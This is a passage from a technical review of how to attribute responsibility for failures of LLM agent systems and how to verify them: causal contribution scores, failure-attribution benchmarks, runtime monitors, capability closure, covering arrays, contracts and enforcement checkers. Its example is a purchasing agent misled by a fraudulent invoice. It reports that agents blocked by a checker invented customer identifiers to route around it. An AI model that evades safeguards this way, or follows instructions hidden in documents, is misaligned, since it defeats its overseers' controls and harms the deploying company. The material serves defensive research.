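The three contributions add up to 0.47, although the probability of harm was only 0.30. The calculation is correct. Some routes to the loss need two parties at once, so neutralising either party closes the route, and each gets credit for the whole of it. One set of routes that fits the numbers is this:

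| What the loss requires | Probability | Counts towards κ of |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions of the skill author and the platform operator | 0.15 | Both |
| Decisions of the skill author and the model provider | 0.02 | Both |
| Decisions of the skill author only | 0.08 | Skill author |
| Decisions of the platform operator only | 0.05 | Platform operator |
| Total | 0.30 | |

The first two rows count twice, which adds 0.17 and brings the sum to 0.47. Other sets of routes would give the same three values of κ, so an investigator who has only those values can't tell exactly how the parties' decisions combined. The arrows on the map have the same limitation when causes are joint.

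The opposite problem arises when either of two components is enough to cause the failure. Suppose the lookup skill puts confidential invoice text into its queries, and the platform operator's error-reporting software sends the same text to another outside company. The probability of a leak is 1. It stays at 1 with the lookup skill neutralised, because the text still leaks through the error reports, so the skill author's κ is 1 − 1 = 0. The platform operator's κ is also 0, for the same reason.

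Hu and colleagues state that κ is positive if and only if a party contributed. By that definition, neither party contributed to a leak that both caused, and any scheme that shares responsibility in proportion to κ would assign none to either. Neutralising both together gives 1 − 0 = 1, which shows their joint contribution. An investigator therefore has to test groups of parties as well as individuals, and four parties form 15 groups, including each party alone.

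Hu and colleagues call κ "a theoretical anchor rather than a directly observed quantity". They suggest approximating it from execution records, permission limits, replays with something changed, and controlled removal of components. The replays can require many runs, especially when a component's contribution is small. With a conventional statistical test, detecting a fall from 0.30 to 0.05 takes about 35 runs with the original component and 35 with a neutral replacement. Detecting a fall from 0.30 to 0.28 takes about 8,000 runs with each. An investigator could therefore establish the skill author's large contribution quickly, but might never distinguish the model provider's small one from zero.

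### Finding the step that went wrong

Most experiments address a simpler task called failure attribution, in which a program reads the log of a failed run and names the agent and step responsible. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) defines a decisive error as a step whose correction would have turned failure into success, and the root cause as the earliest such step. This test is in effect κ for a single step, where the correction lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.

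Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced the best-known benchmark, Who&When, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). It contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems in which people marked the responsible agent and step. The best results were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. The first figure is higher partly because naming the agent is easier. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in a run, so a program can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

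In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues addressed the shortage of labelled examples by replaying failed runs with individual steps corrected and by planting errors in successful runs. This gave them evidence of which step mattered. A small model trained on these examples outperformed much larger general-purpose models on Who&When. Of the methods described here, this one comes closest to measuring a cause, because it involves changing a step and observing the result.

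Later methods have also improved speed. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) reports identifying steps on Who&When better than methods based on language models, in 79% less time than the fastest of them. Part of StepFinder's score depends on where in the run a step occurs. That may help on a benchmark where errors cluster in certain places, but it isn't evidence of what caused a particular failure. *DCFA*, published in September 2026, still describes existing methods as often shallow and weaker on long logs, although it is promoting an alternative.

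Results from different benchmarks are hard to compare because researchers disagree about which step a program should identify. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses the earliest step after which failure is inevitable, instead of the earliest decisive error. In the fraud case, adding an account check to the model's initial plan would have prevented the loss, so the earliest decisive error may come before the agent opens the invoice. The loss becomes inevitable only when the payment tool sends the money. A program that identified the initial plan would then be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other.

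The labels treated as correct answers are uncertain too. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) notes that human annotators often disagree. Its own method has a language model read the log and judge which correction would have reversed the outcome, without rerunning anything. A high score would show that the program agrees with the labels, but not that the correction works.

A failure may also have more than one correct explanation. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for several steps in one run to meet the test for a decisive error. *ASCon* (2026) allows an answer to include several agents, steps and types of failure. However, if two errors would each have caused the failure alone, correcting only one would not prevent it. No step is then decisive, so the standard definition identifies no root cause, which is the same gap that gave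 both parties a κ of zero.

For the purchasing agent, naming the responsible agent would be useless because the same model chooses every step. The company needs to know whether to question the skill author, the platform operator or its own staff. Hu and colleagues propose a list linking each component to the party that developed, deployed or maintained it. This works if the error is in a component's output. In the fraud case, however, the skills' outputs were accurate, but the account check never happened, so the log has no entry for it.

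### Predicting failure from an unfinished run

Hu and colleagues argue that their monitoring trial shows κ can be estimated while an agent is running. They used runs from WebArena, TAU2Bench, SkillsBench and TerminalBench, which is a set of command-line tasks. They first converted every run into a standard list of steps, with fields such as action, tool and result. A small learned program then replaced each step with one of a limited set of symbols, chosen to help predict failure.

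Four kinds of monitor read these symbols. Two were neural networks and two were finite-state machines, which keep track of a run by moving between a fixed number of states. One of the finite-state machines was simple enough for a person to inspect its states and see what the agent had been doing in each. These are some examples:

| Benchmark | What the agent was doing | Failure risk | Average point in the run |
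|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Returning to the homepage early | 0.857 | 25% |
| WebArena | Typing an explicit error message, such as "out of stock" | 0.548 | 81% |
| WebArena | Entering a misaligned search query | 0.510 | 25% |
| WebArena | Going back through several pages | 0.085 | 83% |
| TAU2Bench | Making repeated lookups in mid-conversation | 0.357 | 57% |
| TAU2Bench | Greeting and identifying the customer | 0.031 | 25% |

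A monitor had to raise an alarm only when the run would end in failure in fewer than a fixed number of steps. The monitors seem to respond to what the agent is doing, and not just to how close the run is to ending. Among the WebArena states, a misaligned search has a high risk even though it happens early, while going back through several pages happens late but has a low risk.

Even so, the warnings are not necessarily easy to use. If the risk figures are frequencies, about half of the alarms for a misaligned search would occur in runs that were not about to fail. The early warnings may also leave a person little time to intervene. The homepage state occurred on average a quarter of the way through a run, but on that reading 86% of cases would have had few steps left, so those runs must mostly have been short.

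The claim about κ goes further beyond the evidence. Hu and colleagues say the trial shows that the probability of harm can be estimated from the agent's current state and planned actions. But the monitors saw only past steps, and the outcome was task failure, not harm. Such a trial would count the fraudulent payment as a success, because the agent dealt with the invoice as the employee asked. A monitor trained on those labels would learn to classify similar runs as safe.

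Calculating κ requires both the probability of harm and the probability of harm with one party's decisions neutralised. Even an accurate forecast of harm would supply only the first, and the trial never changed anyone's component to estimate the second. A warning sign can predict a failure without causing it. When an agent on WebArena types "out of stock", the run is often about to fail, but stopping the agent from typing those words would probably not prevent the failure. A misaligned search may also predict failure without causing it, so tracing the search back to the skill developer does not show that the developer's decisions caused the failure.

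To estimate κ, an experimenter would have to return to the point of the warning, replace one party's component with a neutral version, continue the run from there many times, and compare the failure rates. The company could try this with the purchasing agent if it saved the agent's full state at each step and connected the payment tool to a simulated bank.

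## How can combinations be verified when there are too many to test?

A company can feasibly replay one saved run many times with one component neutralised. The second readiness condition requires much more testing. Hu and colleagues write that verification must cover "all component combinations with nonzero co-activation probability". Components co-activate if the agent uses them in the same run.

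A language model chooses its steps partly at random, so any tool it can call has some chance of being used in any run. Taken literally, the condition therefore covers nearly every grouping of the installed components. With n components, there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 groupings of two or more.

| Components | Groupings of two or more |
|---|---|
| 6 | 57 |
| 10 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 1,048,555 |
| 30 | About 1.07 billion |

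These figures ignore order, which can matter. An agent can leak a confidential file through a web search if it reads the file before searching, but not if it reads it afterwards. Six components can run in 1,950 sequences of two or more if each is used at most once, and there is no limit to the number of sequences if the agent can keep reusing components.

### Reducing the number of combinations

Components that cannot influence each other do not need to be tested together. If a company divides twenty components among four separate agents, with five in each, every agent has 26 possible groupings of two or more components. That makes 104 groupings in total, compared with more than a million for one agent with all twenty components.

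This works only if the four agents don't share a memory store, a login or a folder, because text from one could then still reach another. The condition is worded too narrowly here because it counts only components that are active in the same run. Text that the invoice-reading skill extracts on Monday can stay in memory and affect a payment on Tuesday, in a run that never uses the skill. Testers should therefore group components that share memory, even if they never run together.

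The purchasing agent could be split into one agent that reads invoices and another that looks up suppliers and pays them. If the first can pass the second only a supplier's name, an amount and an account number, and ordinary software checks the format of all three, very little of a confidential file can reach the internet. The split would not prevent the fraud, because the first agent could still pass on the false account number.

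A deployer can also fix the order of steps in advance instead of leaving it to the model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic survey of ways to verify agents, describes AgentProof, a program that checks fixed workflows before they run. Of 18 workflows, 55% failed a rule that required human approval. AgentProof takes less than a second on a workflow with 5,000 nodes, but it can't check steps that a model plans during a run, and most deployed agents plan this way.

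Testers can also skip combinations that rarely occur. If two skills never appear together in 3,000 logged runs, the chance of their appearing together in any given run is probably below 0.1%. But rarity is a poor reason to skip a combination that could empty a bank account, since an attacker may be able to trigger it even if ordinary use does not.

### Working out everything an agent could do

One alternative to running combinations is to calculate what they make possible. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, March 2026) describes an agent as a set of capabilities and a list of rules. Each rule names one or more capabilities that together produce another. The closure of a set of capabilities is everything the agent can reach from it by applying the rules repeatedly. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing on a list of forbidden capabilities.

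Spera proves that two safe sets of capabilities can form an unsafe set when combined. The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and one rule, that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ cannot reach f, but an agent with both can. This could not happen if every rule had a single condition, because everything the combined agent could reach would also be reachable by at least one of the two separate agents.

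Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. Logicians have known of the same effect for decades, as have security researchers, who study how attackers combine harmless permissions. The theorem is still useful for assessing readiness because it shows that checking components one at a time, however carefully, cannot establish that the whole agent is safe unless something else excludes rules with joint conditions.

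The closure itself is easy to compute:

1. Give each rule a counter equal to its number of conditions.
2. Put the agent's starting capabilities on a list.
3. Take a capability off the list, and lower by one the counter of every rule that needs it.
4. When a counter reaches zero, add what that rule produces to the list, unless the agent already has it.
5. Stop when the list is empty, and look for forbidden capabilities among those reached.

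Suppose the purchasing agent starts with three capabilities: reading company files, passing text between components and sending queries to the internet. The first rule is that an agent that can read files and pass text can show file text to the model. The second is that an agent that can show file text to the model and send internet queries can leak that text outside the company, which is forbidden. Each rule's counter starts at two because the rule has two conditions. The three starting capabilities lower the first counter to zero and the second to one. The first rule then adds showing file text to the model to the list of capabilities, which lowers the second counter to zero, and the program reports a possible leak.

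With n capabilities and m rules of at most k conditions each, the work grows in proportion to n + mk. An agent with 100 capabilities and 1,000 rules of up to three conditions would need roughly 3,100 steps, which a computer finishes almost instantly.

The tester does not have to repeat this calculation for each combination. In Spera's model, adding a capability never takes another away, so every subset of a safe set is also safe. If the closure of all twenty components contains nothing forbidden, that one calculation is enough to clear all 1,048,555 combinations.

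This result depends on an assumption that does not hold for safeguards. If the company removes a component that compares account numbers, the agent becomes more dangerous, but the closure can only shrink. Adding a component can also weaken a safeguard. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, adding a second skill made agents use the first one less, so if the first skill contains a safeguard, the addition can in effect remove it. Closure is therefore suitable for harms that require certain abilities, such as a leak, but not for harms caused by a missing check, such as the fraud.

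A useful agent will often fail the test because many jobs require both files and the internet. The company then needs to know which components to separate, so it looks for a minimal unsafe set, which is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any single member is removed. To find one, the company removes each component in turn and leaves it out only if the rest are still unsafe. This takes about twenty closure calculations for twenty components.

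Finding all the minimal unsafe sets is much harder because there can be so many. Suppose a harm requires ten ingredients, and each can come from either of two different components. The twenty components then contain 2¹⁰, or 1,024, minimal unsafe sets, and breaking up one leaves the other 1,023. Finding the smallest unsafe set is also hard, because no known method does it quickly in every case.

Spera places the difficulty in checking whether a single set is minimal. One of the paper's theorems states that this check is coNP-complete, which would mean that no known method is fast in general. By the paper's own definition, however, the check takes one closure calculation for the whole set and one more with each member removed, or six calculations for a set of five components.

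Spera measured how often joint conditions occur in practice, using 900 runs from two collections of tasks that require several tools. In 42.6% of the runs (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%), at least one step needed two or more earlier results together. This is good evidence that diagrams with only simple arrows leave out conditions that occur in practice. The percentage does not measure how often combinations are dangerous, because most joint conditions are harmless. Booking a flight, for example, may require both a price and a visa check.

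The figure also comes from an automatic rule for spotting joint conditions, and people checked that rule on a tenth of the runs. Spera planned to repeat the count on two more collections, with independent labels, but had no results when the paper appeared.

Spera works for Minerva CQ, a California company, and a provisional patent covers the method. These commercial interests are a reason for more caution about the paper's claims of practical value, since Spera has not yet tested the method on an agent in use. They matter little for the theorem, which readers can check in a few minutes.

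A clean result shows only that the listed rules lead to nothing on the forbidden list. If the company forgets to list that error reports are sent outside the company, the calculation will not reveal it. The result also depends on accurate labels. Wang and colleagues used a simple, related method to check pairs of skills, and most of what it flagged was not a real risk.

### Testing a small number of configurations

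A covering array is a set of test configurations in which every pair of components is tested with both installed, with neither installed, and with each installed without the other. For six optional skills, labelled A to F, six configurations are enough.

| Configuration | Skills installed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | All six |
| 3 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, D, E |
| 5 | B, D, F |
| 6 | C, E, F |

For example, configuration 2 has both skills A and F, configuration 1 has neither, configuration 3 has A without F, and configuration 5 has F without A. All fifteen pairs of skills are covered in this way because each skill is on in a different two of the last four configurations. Testing every possible combination of skills would take 64 configurations.

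The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of components. Twenty components form 190 pairs, each with four on/off settings, and eight configurations cover all 760 settings. One configuration has every component off, one has every component on, and the other six have ten on each. Each component is on in a different set of three of those six, which is possible because there are exactly twenty ways to choose three from six. So for any two components, at least one of the six configurations has the first on and the second off, and at least one has the reverse. The all-off and all-on configurations cover the other two settings.

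Testing only the full agent can miss failures, even though it contains every pair of components. With everything installed, one skill can displace another, so the test may never trigger a dangerous pair. Other failures appear only when a component is absent. For example, if one skill contains a safeguard against a danger in another, the tester also needs to run the agent with the dangerous skill but without the one containing the safeguard.

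The method relies on the observation that most faults in conventional software depend on only one or two particular settings, and few depend on many. There is little evidence on whether this is true of agents, and there are some reasons to doubt it. The "dropper" in Wang and colleagues' study needs three capabilities, which could come from three different skills. Eighteen configurations would cover every combination of settings for any three of twenty components, so testing for faults like this is manageable.

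A more serious difficulty is that some failures don't come from a small set of causes. Agents choose the right skill less often as the library grows, and no particular pair of skills causes the decline. Failures also depend on the text an agent reads. With all its components installed, the purchasing agent can handle a thousand honest invoices and still pay the first fraudulent one. A tester can treat the invoice as another setting, honest or fraudulent, but has to think of a kind of fraud before testing for it.

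Testers control which components are available to the model, but not which ones it uses. If two skills are both installed in 300 runs but the model never calls them together, those runs provide no evidence about the combination. Testers therefore need to check each run's log to confirm that the model used the intended components.

### How many runs does each configuration need?

Each configuration of an agent needs repeated runs, because the agent may behave well 99 times and badly the next, even with the same input. One run can be enough for conventional software, which usually gives the same result each time. If an agent has no failures in N independent runs, its true failure rate is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. For example, 300 runs without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 1%.

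Testing eight configurations 300 times each takes 2,400 runs and gives 95% confidence in each bound separately. For 95% confidence that all eight bounds hold at once, each configuration needs about 505 runs, or about 4,000 in total. Testing every combination of twenty components 300 times each would take more than 300 million runs.

Even the 1% bound may be too high. If the company processes 500 invoices a month, a 1% failure rate would mean about five bad payments a month. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean runs per configuration, and either bound applies to real invoices only if the test invoices resemble them.

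Someone must also decide whether each run failed, and few companies will have people read 2,400 logs. Language models can read them instead, but they make mistakes. Dantas and colleagues cite a study in which language models caught up to 90% of the faults in plans for household tasks and raised no false alarms. They rate the study as having a high risk of bias, partly because this kind of work rarely includes thorough comparisons with known answers.

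When no failures are detected in 300 runs, a judge that misses one failure in ten raises the bound only from 1% to about 1.1%, while a judge that misses half raises it to 2%. But a deployer usually doesn't know the miss rate, and it may be highest for the unfamiliar failures that combinations produce. In Wang and colleagues' audit, more than half of the confirmed risks came from the minority of cases where two language-model judges disagreed.

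False alarms are also a problem because a person has to review each one. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe runs would produce nearly 50 false alarms in 2,400 runs. Where possible, it is better to avoid using a judge. For example, the company can connect the payment tool to a simulated bank and have an ordinary program check whether money went to an account that the company had never paid before.

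### Contracts between components

An assume-guarantee contract states what a component needs from its surroundings and what it promises in return. If the assumption fails, the component has not broken its contract, whatever happens next. Contracts for the purchasing agent might look like this:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice-reading skill | The file is a legible invoice | The account number returned is the one printed |
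| Supplier-lookup skill | The input is only a supplier's name | The answer shows whether that supplier is registered |
| Memory | Its notes come from completed payments | It returns the account numbers used before |
| Payment tool | The account number matches one used before | It pays exactly the amount and account requested |

A tester verifies the combination by checking each component against its own contract, then checking that some part of the agent guarantees each assumption. In this table, no component guarantees the payment tool's assumption. Memory returns the old account numbers, but nothing compares them with the new one. Nothing ensures that the lookup skill receives only a name, either. The tester can find both gaps by reading the table before running the agent.

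This is the only one of the four methods that would directly identify the missing check behind the fraud. The work also grows slowly as components are added, since twenty components need twenty contracts and a comparison of their assumptions. But the method works only if somebody writes the right assumption. If a payment tool's contract had assumed only "a valid account number", the tool would have passed, because the fraudster's account number was valid.

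A guarantee about a system that includes a language model will rarely hold every time, so it needs to come with a probability. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to combine such probabilities. It proposes three layers of checks, each of which assumes what the previous layer guarantees. In its example, a care robot is asked to visit three residents' rooms. The first layer checks that the plan follows instructions and policies. The second checks that the robot is certified to act in current conditions, and blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls movement and force.

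The simplest bound follows from the fact that the chance of at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances. If n guarantees hold with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

Pr[all hold] ≥ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)

or zero, if the right-hand side is negative. Three guarantees of 0.99 can fail with a total probability of at most 0.03, so all three hold with a probability of at least 0.97.

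| Number of guarantees at 0.99 | Lowest possible probability that all hold | Probability if failures are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.37 |

The bound in the middle column does not require failures to be independent, which is useful when several components rely on the same language model. But it becomes useless for large systems. For a hundred guarantees of 0.99 each, the bound is zero, although the true probability that they all hold could be as high as 0.99 if the failures always happened together.

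For an overall probability of at least 0.99 with twenty components, each component's guarantee must hold with probability 0.9995. Showing this by testing takes about 6,000 runs without a failure for each component, or 120,000 in total. Contracts remove the need to test every combination, but they require much stronger evidence about each component.

Bensalem and colleagues get a more precise figure by measuring each layer only on runs where the earlier ones succeeded. If the first guarantee holds in 99% of runs, the second in 99.5% of those, and the third in 99.8% of the runs where the first two hold, then all three hold in 98.3% of runs, the product of the three figures. The result is exact if the three figures are, but in practice they are estimates, and an error in any one of them causes an error in the result.

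They acknowledge that the estimates are hard to obtain, because each step of an agent's run depends on earlier ones and a tester can't treat the steps as independent trials. Their framework also covers only single agents. It doesn't certify messages from another agent, which could mislead the first agent even if no single message contained an obviously harmful instruction. They argue that safe deployment requires all three layers, but they present no experiment with a working agent. Two of them also co-wrote the readiness condition.

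### Blocking dangerous actions during a run

The last method places a checker between the model and its tools. The checker inspects each proposed call and blocks any that break a rule, without trying to predict which combinations will cause trouble. For example, a rule against payments to unfamiliar accounts applies whichever combination led to the request.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents such a checker, called ContrAgent. A developer writes each rule as a contract about tool calls, and the software turns it into a finite-state machine. The machine keeps track of the run, so a rule can depend on earlier actions as well as the current one. The paper's example is a policy that requires approval before a refund and limits the refund amount.

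For the purchasing agent, a rule might allow payments only to accounts that the company has paid before, unless an employee approves a new one. The checker would enforce it as follows:

1. At the start of the run, it records that nobody has approved a new account.
2. If an employee approves one, it records the account number.
3. When the model requests a payment, it looks for the account number among earlier payments and in its record of approvals.
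4. If it finds the number, it lets the call through. Otherwise, it blocks the call before any money moves.

For some rules, the checker cannot block a violation. If the agent must notify the accounts department after each payment, it can still comply until the run ends, so the checker can only report a failure afterwards. The company can also run the same machine on old logs to find past violations of a rule it has just written.

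A checker of this kind gives the same verdict every time on the same log, unlike a language-model judge. Xiao and two colleagues report that on four benchmarks, ContrAgent was competitive with such judges and other safeguards, and far faster per call. Two of the three work for Sponsio Labs, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

Runtime enforcement can guarantee that no run breaks the rule if every relevant action passes through the checker and the checker has access to the facts the rule depends on. Account numbers are easy to compare, but confidential text is harder to check because a model can paraphrase a document in a web query so that no pattern matches.

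Blocking an action can also leave the agent unable to do its job. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer service tasks in which enforcement stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, though, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. When the checker blocked one route, the agents often invented customer identifiers to try another. The study used two fairly small open models, which may have failed many of the tasks even without enforcement, and no one has replicated the exact figures.

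Agent-C, another system in the survey, did better because it makes the model produce a permitted action instead of just blocking the forbidden one. It raised GPT-5's compliance with rules about the order of actions from 83.7% to 100%, and its task completion rate from 66.1% to 70.6%. A deployer should therefore measure how many tasks the agent completes safely with the checker on, because counting only blocked actions would make both systems look successful.

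### How strong is the evidence for these methods?

Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 and included 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of agents' plans. They rated the certainty of nine main claims with GRADE, a scheme from medical research. Two claims received a moderate rating. The other seven received the lowest rating, very low, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. Most of these seven rest on a single study in a narrow setting.

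One person chose the survey's studies, and in a later check, three of its authors found ten relevant records that the original search had missed. The survey is therefore incomplete, but it is unlikely to have missed a large body of strong evidence.

One of its findings affects every method that needs written rules. People state safety requirements in ordinary language, but a checker needs them in a formal one. On a benchmark for translating planning problems, GPT-4o produced valid formal text 96.1% of the time, but the text had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones may do much better. This kind of error is still worrying, because a checker given a well-formed but wrong rule will report that everything is fine. The company should have a person write the handful of rules that protect its bank account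 and test them on examples that ought to fail.

Evidence on systems with several agents is even thinner. The survey includes two studies that verified such systems, and both represented the whole system as one machine instead of several agents acting at once. One obstacle is the number of joint states, which reaches ten billion for five agents with 100 states each. For some questions about what a group of agents could bring about, mathematicians have also proved that no algorithm works in every case if the agents remember all their observations but can't see each other's internal state.

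Spera's partial answer is to pool all the agents' capabilities and calculate one closure, which shows whether the group could reach something forbidden. Neither this calculation nor any general method yet shows whether the agents would do so, how likely that is, or whether one agent could deceive another.

This evidence supports using the methods together. Closure can identify dangerous abilities with little computation, contracts can expose missing checks, and runtime rules can stop the few actions that would do the most damage. Covering arrays can then search for failures nobody thought to write a rule for. The readiness condition does not specify which of these methods counts as "verification", although a single closure calculation and 2,400 test runs provide very different kinds of assurance.

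### What must be checked again after a change?

Hu and colleagues want a tester to measure how a new component shifts each party's causal share before it runs alongside the others. In terms of κ, the shift is:

Δκ = κ with the new component − κ without it

This would show whether responsibility had moved, but it is a poor test of danger. In the earlier example, the error reports and the lookup skill would each cause the leak alone, so both parties' κ is 0. If only the error reports were leaking before the company added the skill, the platform operator's κ fell from 1 to 0, and Δκ is −1. Both parties now look blameless, even though the leak has become harder to stop.

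The formula also compares the same run with and without the new component, but an agent with a new skill will often act differently from the start, so there may be no common run to compare. Hu and colleagues define the test only for additions, but suppliers also update components and companies remove them.

What needs repeating depends on the method and on what has changed.

| Method | After adding a skill | After replacing the language model |
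|---|---|---|
| Capability closure | Add its capabilities and rules, then recalculate | Review any rules that depend on what the model can do |
| Covering array | Test the new skill alone and with everything else | Repeat every configuration |
| Contracts | Check its contract and every assumption that relies on it | Estimate every probability again |
| Runtime rules | Make sure its actions pass through the checker | Keep the rules, but measure safe task completion again |

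A companion paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), shows how to update a more detailed map of what an agent could safely acquire next by recalculating only the affected part. For an agent with 100 capabilities, the full map takes about 100 closure calculations, but updating it after a change that affects five capabilities takes only about five. Each calculation takes little compute, so the saving matters mainly for very large systems or for agents that change their own tools during a run.

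Extending the covering array to include a new skill also takes only two new configurations, one with only the new skill and one with every component. The earlier tests already include a configuration with all the old components and one with none, so the two additions complete all four settings for each new pair. At 300 runs each, that makes 600 new runs instead of 2,400. This is minimal coverage, however, because the new skill is tested with each old one only in the full agent, where a third skill might displace either of them.

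Replacing the model requires much more retesting, because it can change which components the agent uses and how it responds to their output. Bensalem and colleagues accept that the structure of their contracts would carry over to a new model but that the probabilities would not. Xie and colleagues measured rates of harmful runs that differed so much between models that an old result may be useless after a replacement.

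Removing a component also calls for a new test, even though computing the closure can never reveal a new danger from a removal. If the company uninstalls the skill that compares account numbers, the remaining components will work exactly as before, but the next fraudulent invoice may go through.

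## What should each party commit to before deployment?

A company can repeat its tests after a change only if it knows about the change. Suppose the skill author releases a new invoice reader overnight and the platform operator installs it automatically. The company's test results then describe an agent it no longer runs. The skill author therefore has to promise to give notice of new versions, and the platform operator has to promise not to install them unannounced.

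Such promises belong in the responsibility envelopes that the third readiness condition requires. Hu and colleagues give no template for one. Besides obligations and limits on intervention, a useful envelope would state what the component cannot do, how much notice the party will give of changes, and what evidence it will keep. Without that evidence, nobody could later tell whether the party had kept its other promises.

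### Draft envelopes for the purchasing agent

The terms and deadlines below are invented.

| | Model provider | Skill author | Platform operator | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligations | Supplies the model version that the company tested | Returns the account number exactly as printed | Pays only accounts on the company's approved list | Maintains the list, and phones a supplier on a known number before changing its account |
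| Known limits | The model may follow instructions hidden in an invoice | The skill does not check who owns an account | The payment tool cannot tell whether a listed account is genuine | Employees do not read every invoice |
| Power to stop or change things | May block access for misuse, but not switch versions unannounced | May withdraw a faulty version, but not alter an installed one | Must freeze payments within 15 minutes of a request, and may not release them | The head of accounts may freeze and release payments |
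| Notice of changes | 60 days before retiring a version | 14 days before a new version, and the same day for a known fault | 30 days before changing the payment tool or memory | Before adding a skill or replacing the model |
| Evidence kept | The model version behind each request | Every released version, with its test results | A complete log of every run | Every change to the approved list, and who made it |

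These drafts divide the missing job of comparing account numbers between the platform operator, which enforces the list, and the company, which decides what goes on it. Both promises are necessary because the list offers no protection if nobody enforces it or if a fraudster can add an account to it by email.

The wording of any power to halt operations matters as much as the obligations. If the agreement states only that the platform operator "may" freeze payments, the company has no grounds for complaint when the operator takes all weekend to do so.

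The company promises to give notice upstream, to its suppliers, whereas Hu and colleagues require promises only to parties downstream. The upstream promise is still worth having, because the platform operator can't test a new skill with its payment tool without knowing that the skill exists.

A cautious skill author might prefer not to write down known limits. If the author warns that the invoice reader does not check who owns an account, the company can plan for that, but the warning is also proof that the author saw the danger.

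Hu and colleagues deal with this by judging foreseeability objectively. A harm is foreseeable to a party if a reasonably informed actor in its role should have anticipated it, given the information the party had or should have had at some time before the harm. An author therefore can't skip the safety assessment and then claim that the harm was unforeseeable. The warning also helps show that the platform operator and the company could foresee the risk.

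### Dividing responsibility by formula

Foreseeability is one of the two things that determine a party's share of responsibility in Hu and colleagues' scheme. The other is κ, the party's causal contribution to the harm. The scheme has three rules:

1. A party's share is proportional to its κ if it could have foreseen the harm, and zero if it could not.
2. The parties' shares and an institutional remainder add up to one.
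3. A party that contributed to a harm it could have foreseen always has a share above zero.

The remainder falls on whoever could have closed the gap through standards, certification, monitoring, incident response or compensation, but failed to do so.

In the earlier example, κ was 0.25 for the skill author, 0.20 for the platform operator and 0.02 for the model provider. Suppose that the first two could have foreseen the fraud and the model provider could not. If c is the constant of proportionality, the shares are:

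- Skill author: 0.25c
- Platform operator: 0.20c
- Model provider: 0
- Institutions: 1 − 0.45c

The skill author and the platform operator therefore share responsibility in the ratio 5:4. But nothing in the three rules fixes c, which can be any positive number up to about 2.22. If each party paid for its share of the $4,000 loss, the amounts could be any of these:

| Choice of c | Skill author | Platform operator | Institutions |
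|---|---|---|---|
| 2.22, so that the parties bear everything | $2,222 | $1,778 | $0 |
| 2.13, so that institutions bear what the model provider would have borne | $2,128 | $1,702 | $170 |
| 1, so that each share equals κ | $1,000 | $800 | $2,200 |
| 0.1 | $100 | $80 | $3,820 |

Hu and colleagues define the institutional share as whatever the parties' shares leave over, so the second rule doesn't make the proportionality precise, although they state that it does. It would if something else determined the institutional share. The third rule excludes only c = 0. The second row of the table may be closest to their intention, since it gives institutions only the part that no party could have foreseen, but they don't specify that allocation. They also don't say who bears the remainder if no institution had the power to close the gap.

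The formula gives the fraudster no share because it covers only the parties that developed, deployed or maintained a component. This makes sense if the aim is to divide the remaining loss after the police have failed to find the fraudster, but it doesn't fully establish who was responsible for that loss.

The example also leaves out the company. If requiring a phone call before paying a new account would have lowered the risk by 0.25, the ratio becomes 5:4:5. With no share set aside for institutions, the skill author's share falls from 56% to 36%.

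This scheme treats foreseeability as yes or no, so a single finding can override the causal analysis. If an investigator decides that the skill author could not have foreseen the fraud, the author's share of responsibility drops from the largest to zero. When two components each leak the same file, so that both parties' κ is zero, the scheme assigns all responsibility for the leak to institutions.

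### Can the parties agree on weights?

Hu and colleagues want more detail than one share for each party. They list eight dimensions of responsibility: law, morality, standards, regulation, ethics, values, practice and professionalism. For each harm, an investigator fills in a table, which they call a responsibility tensor, with an entry between 0 and 1 for each party on each dimension that applies. A party's total share is the weighted sum of its entries:

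share = w₁ × entry on dimension 1 + w₂ × entry on dimension 2 + …

The weights are positive, add up to one, and are part of the responsibility envelope. The following entries are invented and assume that only standards and practice apply to the fraud.

| | Standards | Practice | Total with equal weights | Total with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill author | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
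| Platform operator | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Institutions | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When practice and standards have equal weight, the ratio of the skill author to the platform operator is 5:4, as the first rule requires. If practice counts three times as much as standards, the ratio becomes 4:5, but the first rule still requires 5:4 because neither party's κ has changed.

The table and the rule both hold for every choice of weights only if the two parties stay at 5:4 on each dimension. The weights then affect how much responsibility goes to institutions, but not how the rest is divided between the parties. Any weights the parties negotiate would therefore either break the formula or leave the ratio between them unchanged.

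Hu and colleagues illustrate the table with their monitor for web-browsing agents. Besides misaligned search queries, the monitor linked failure to opening a new tab and going to Google, which had a failure risk of 0.434 and occurred on average 40% of the way through a run.

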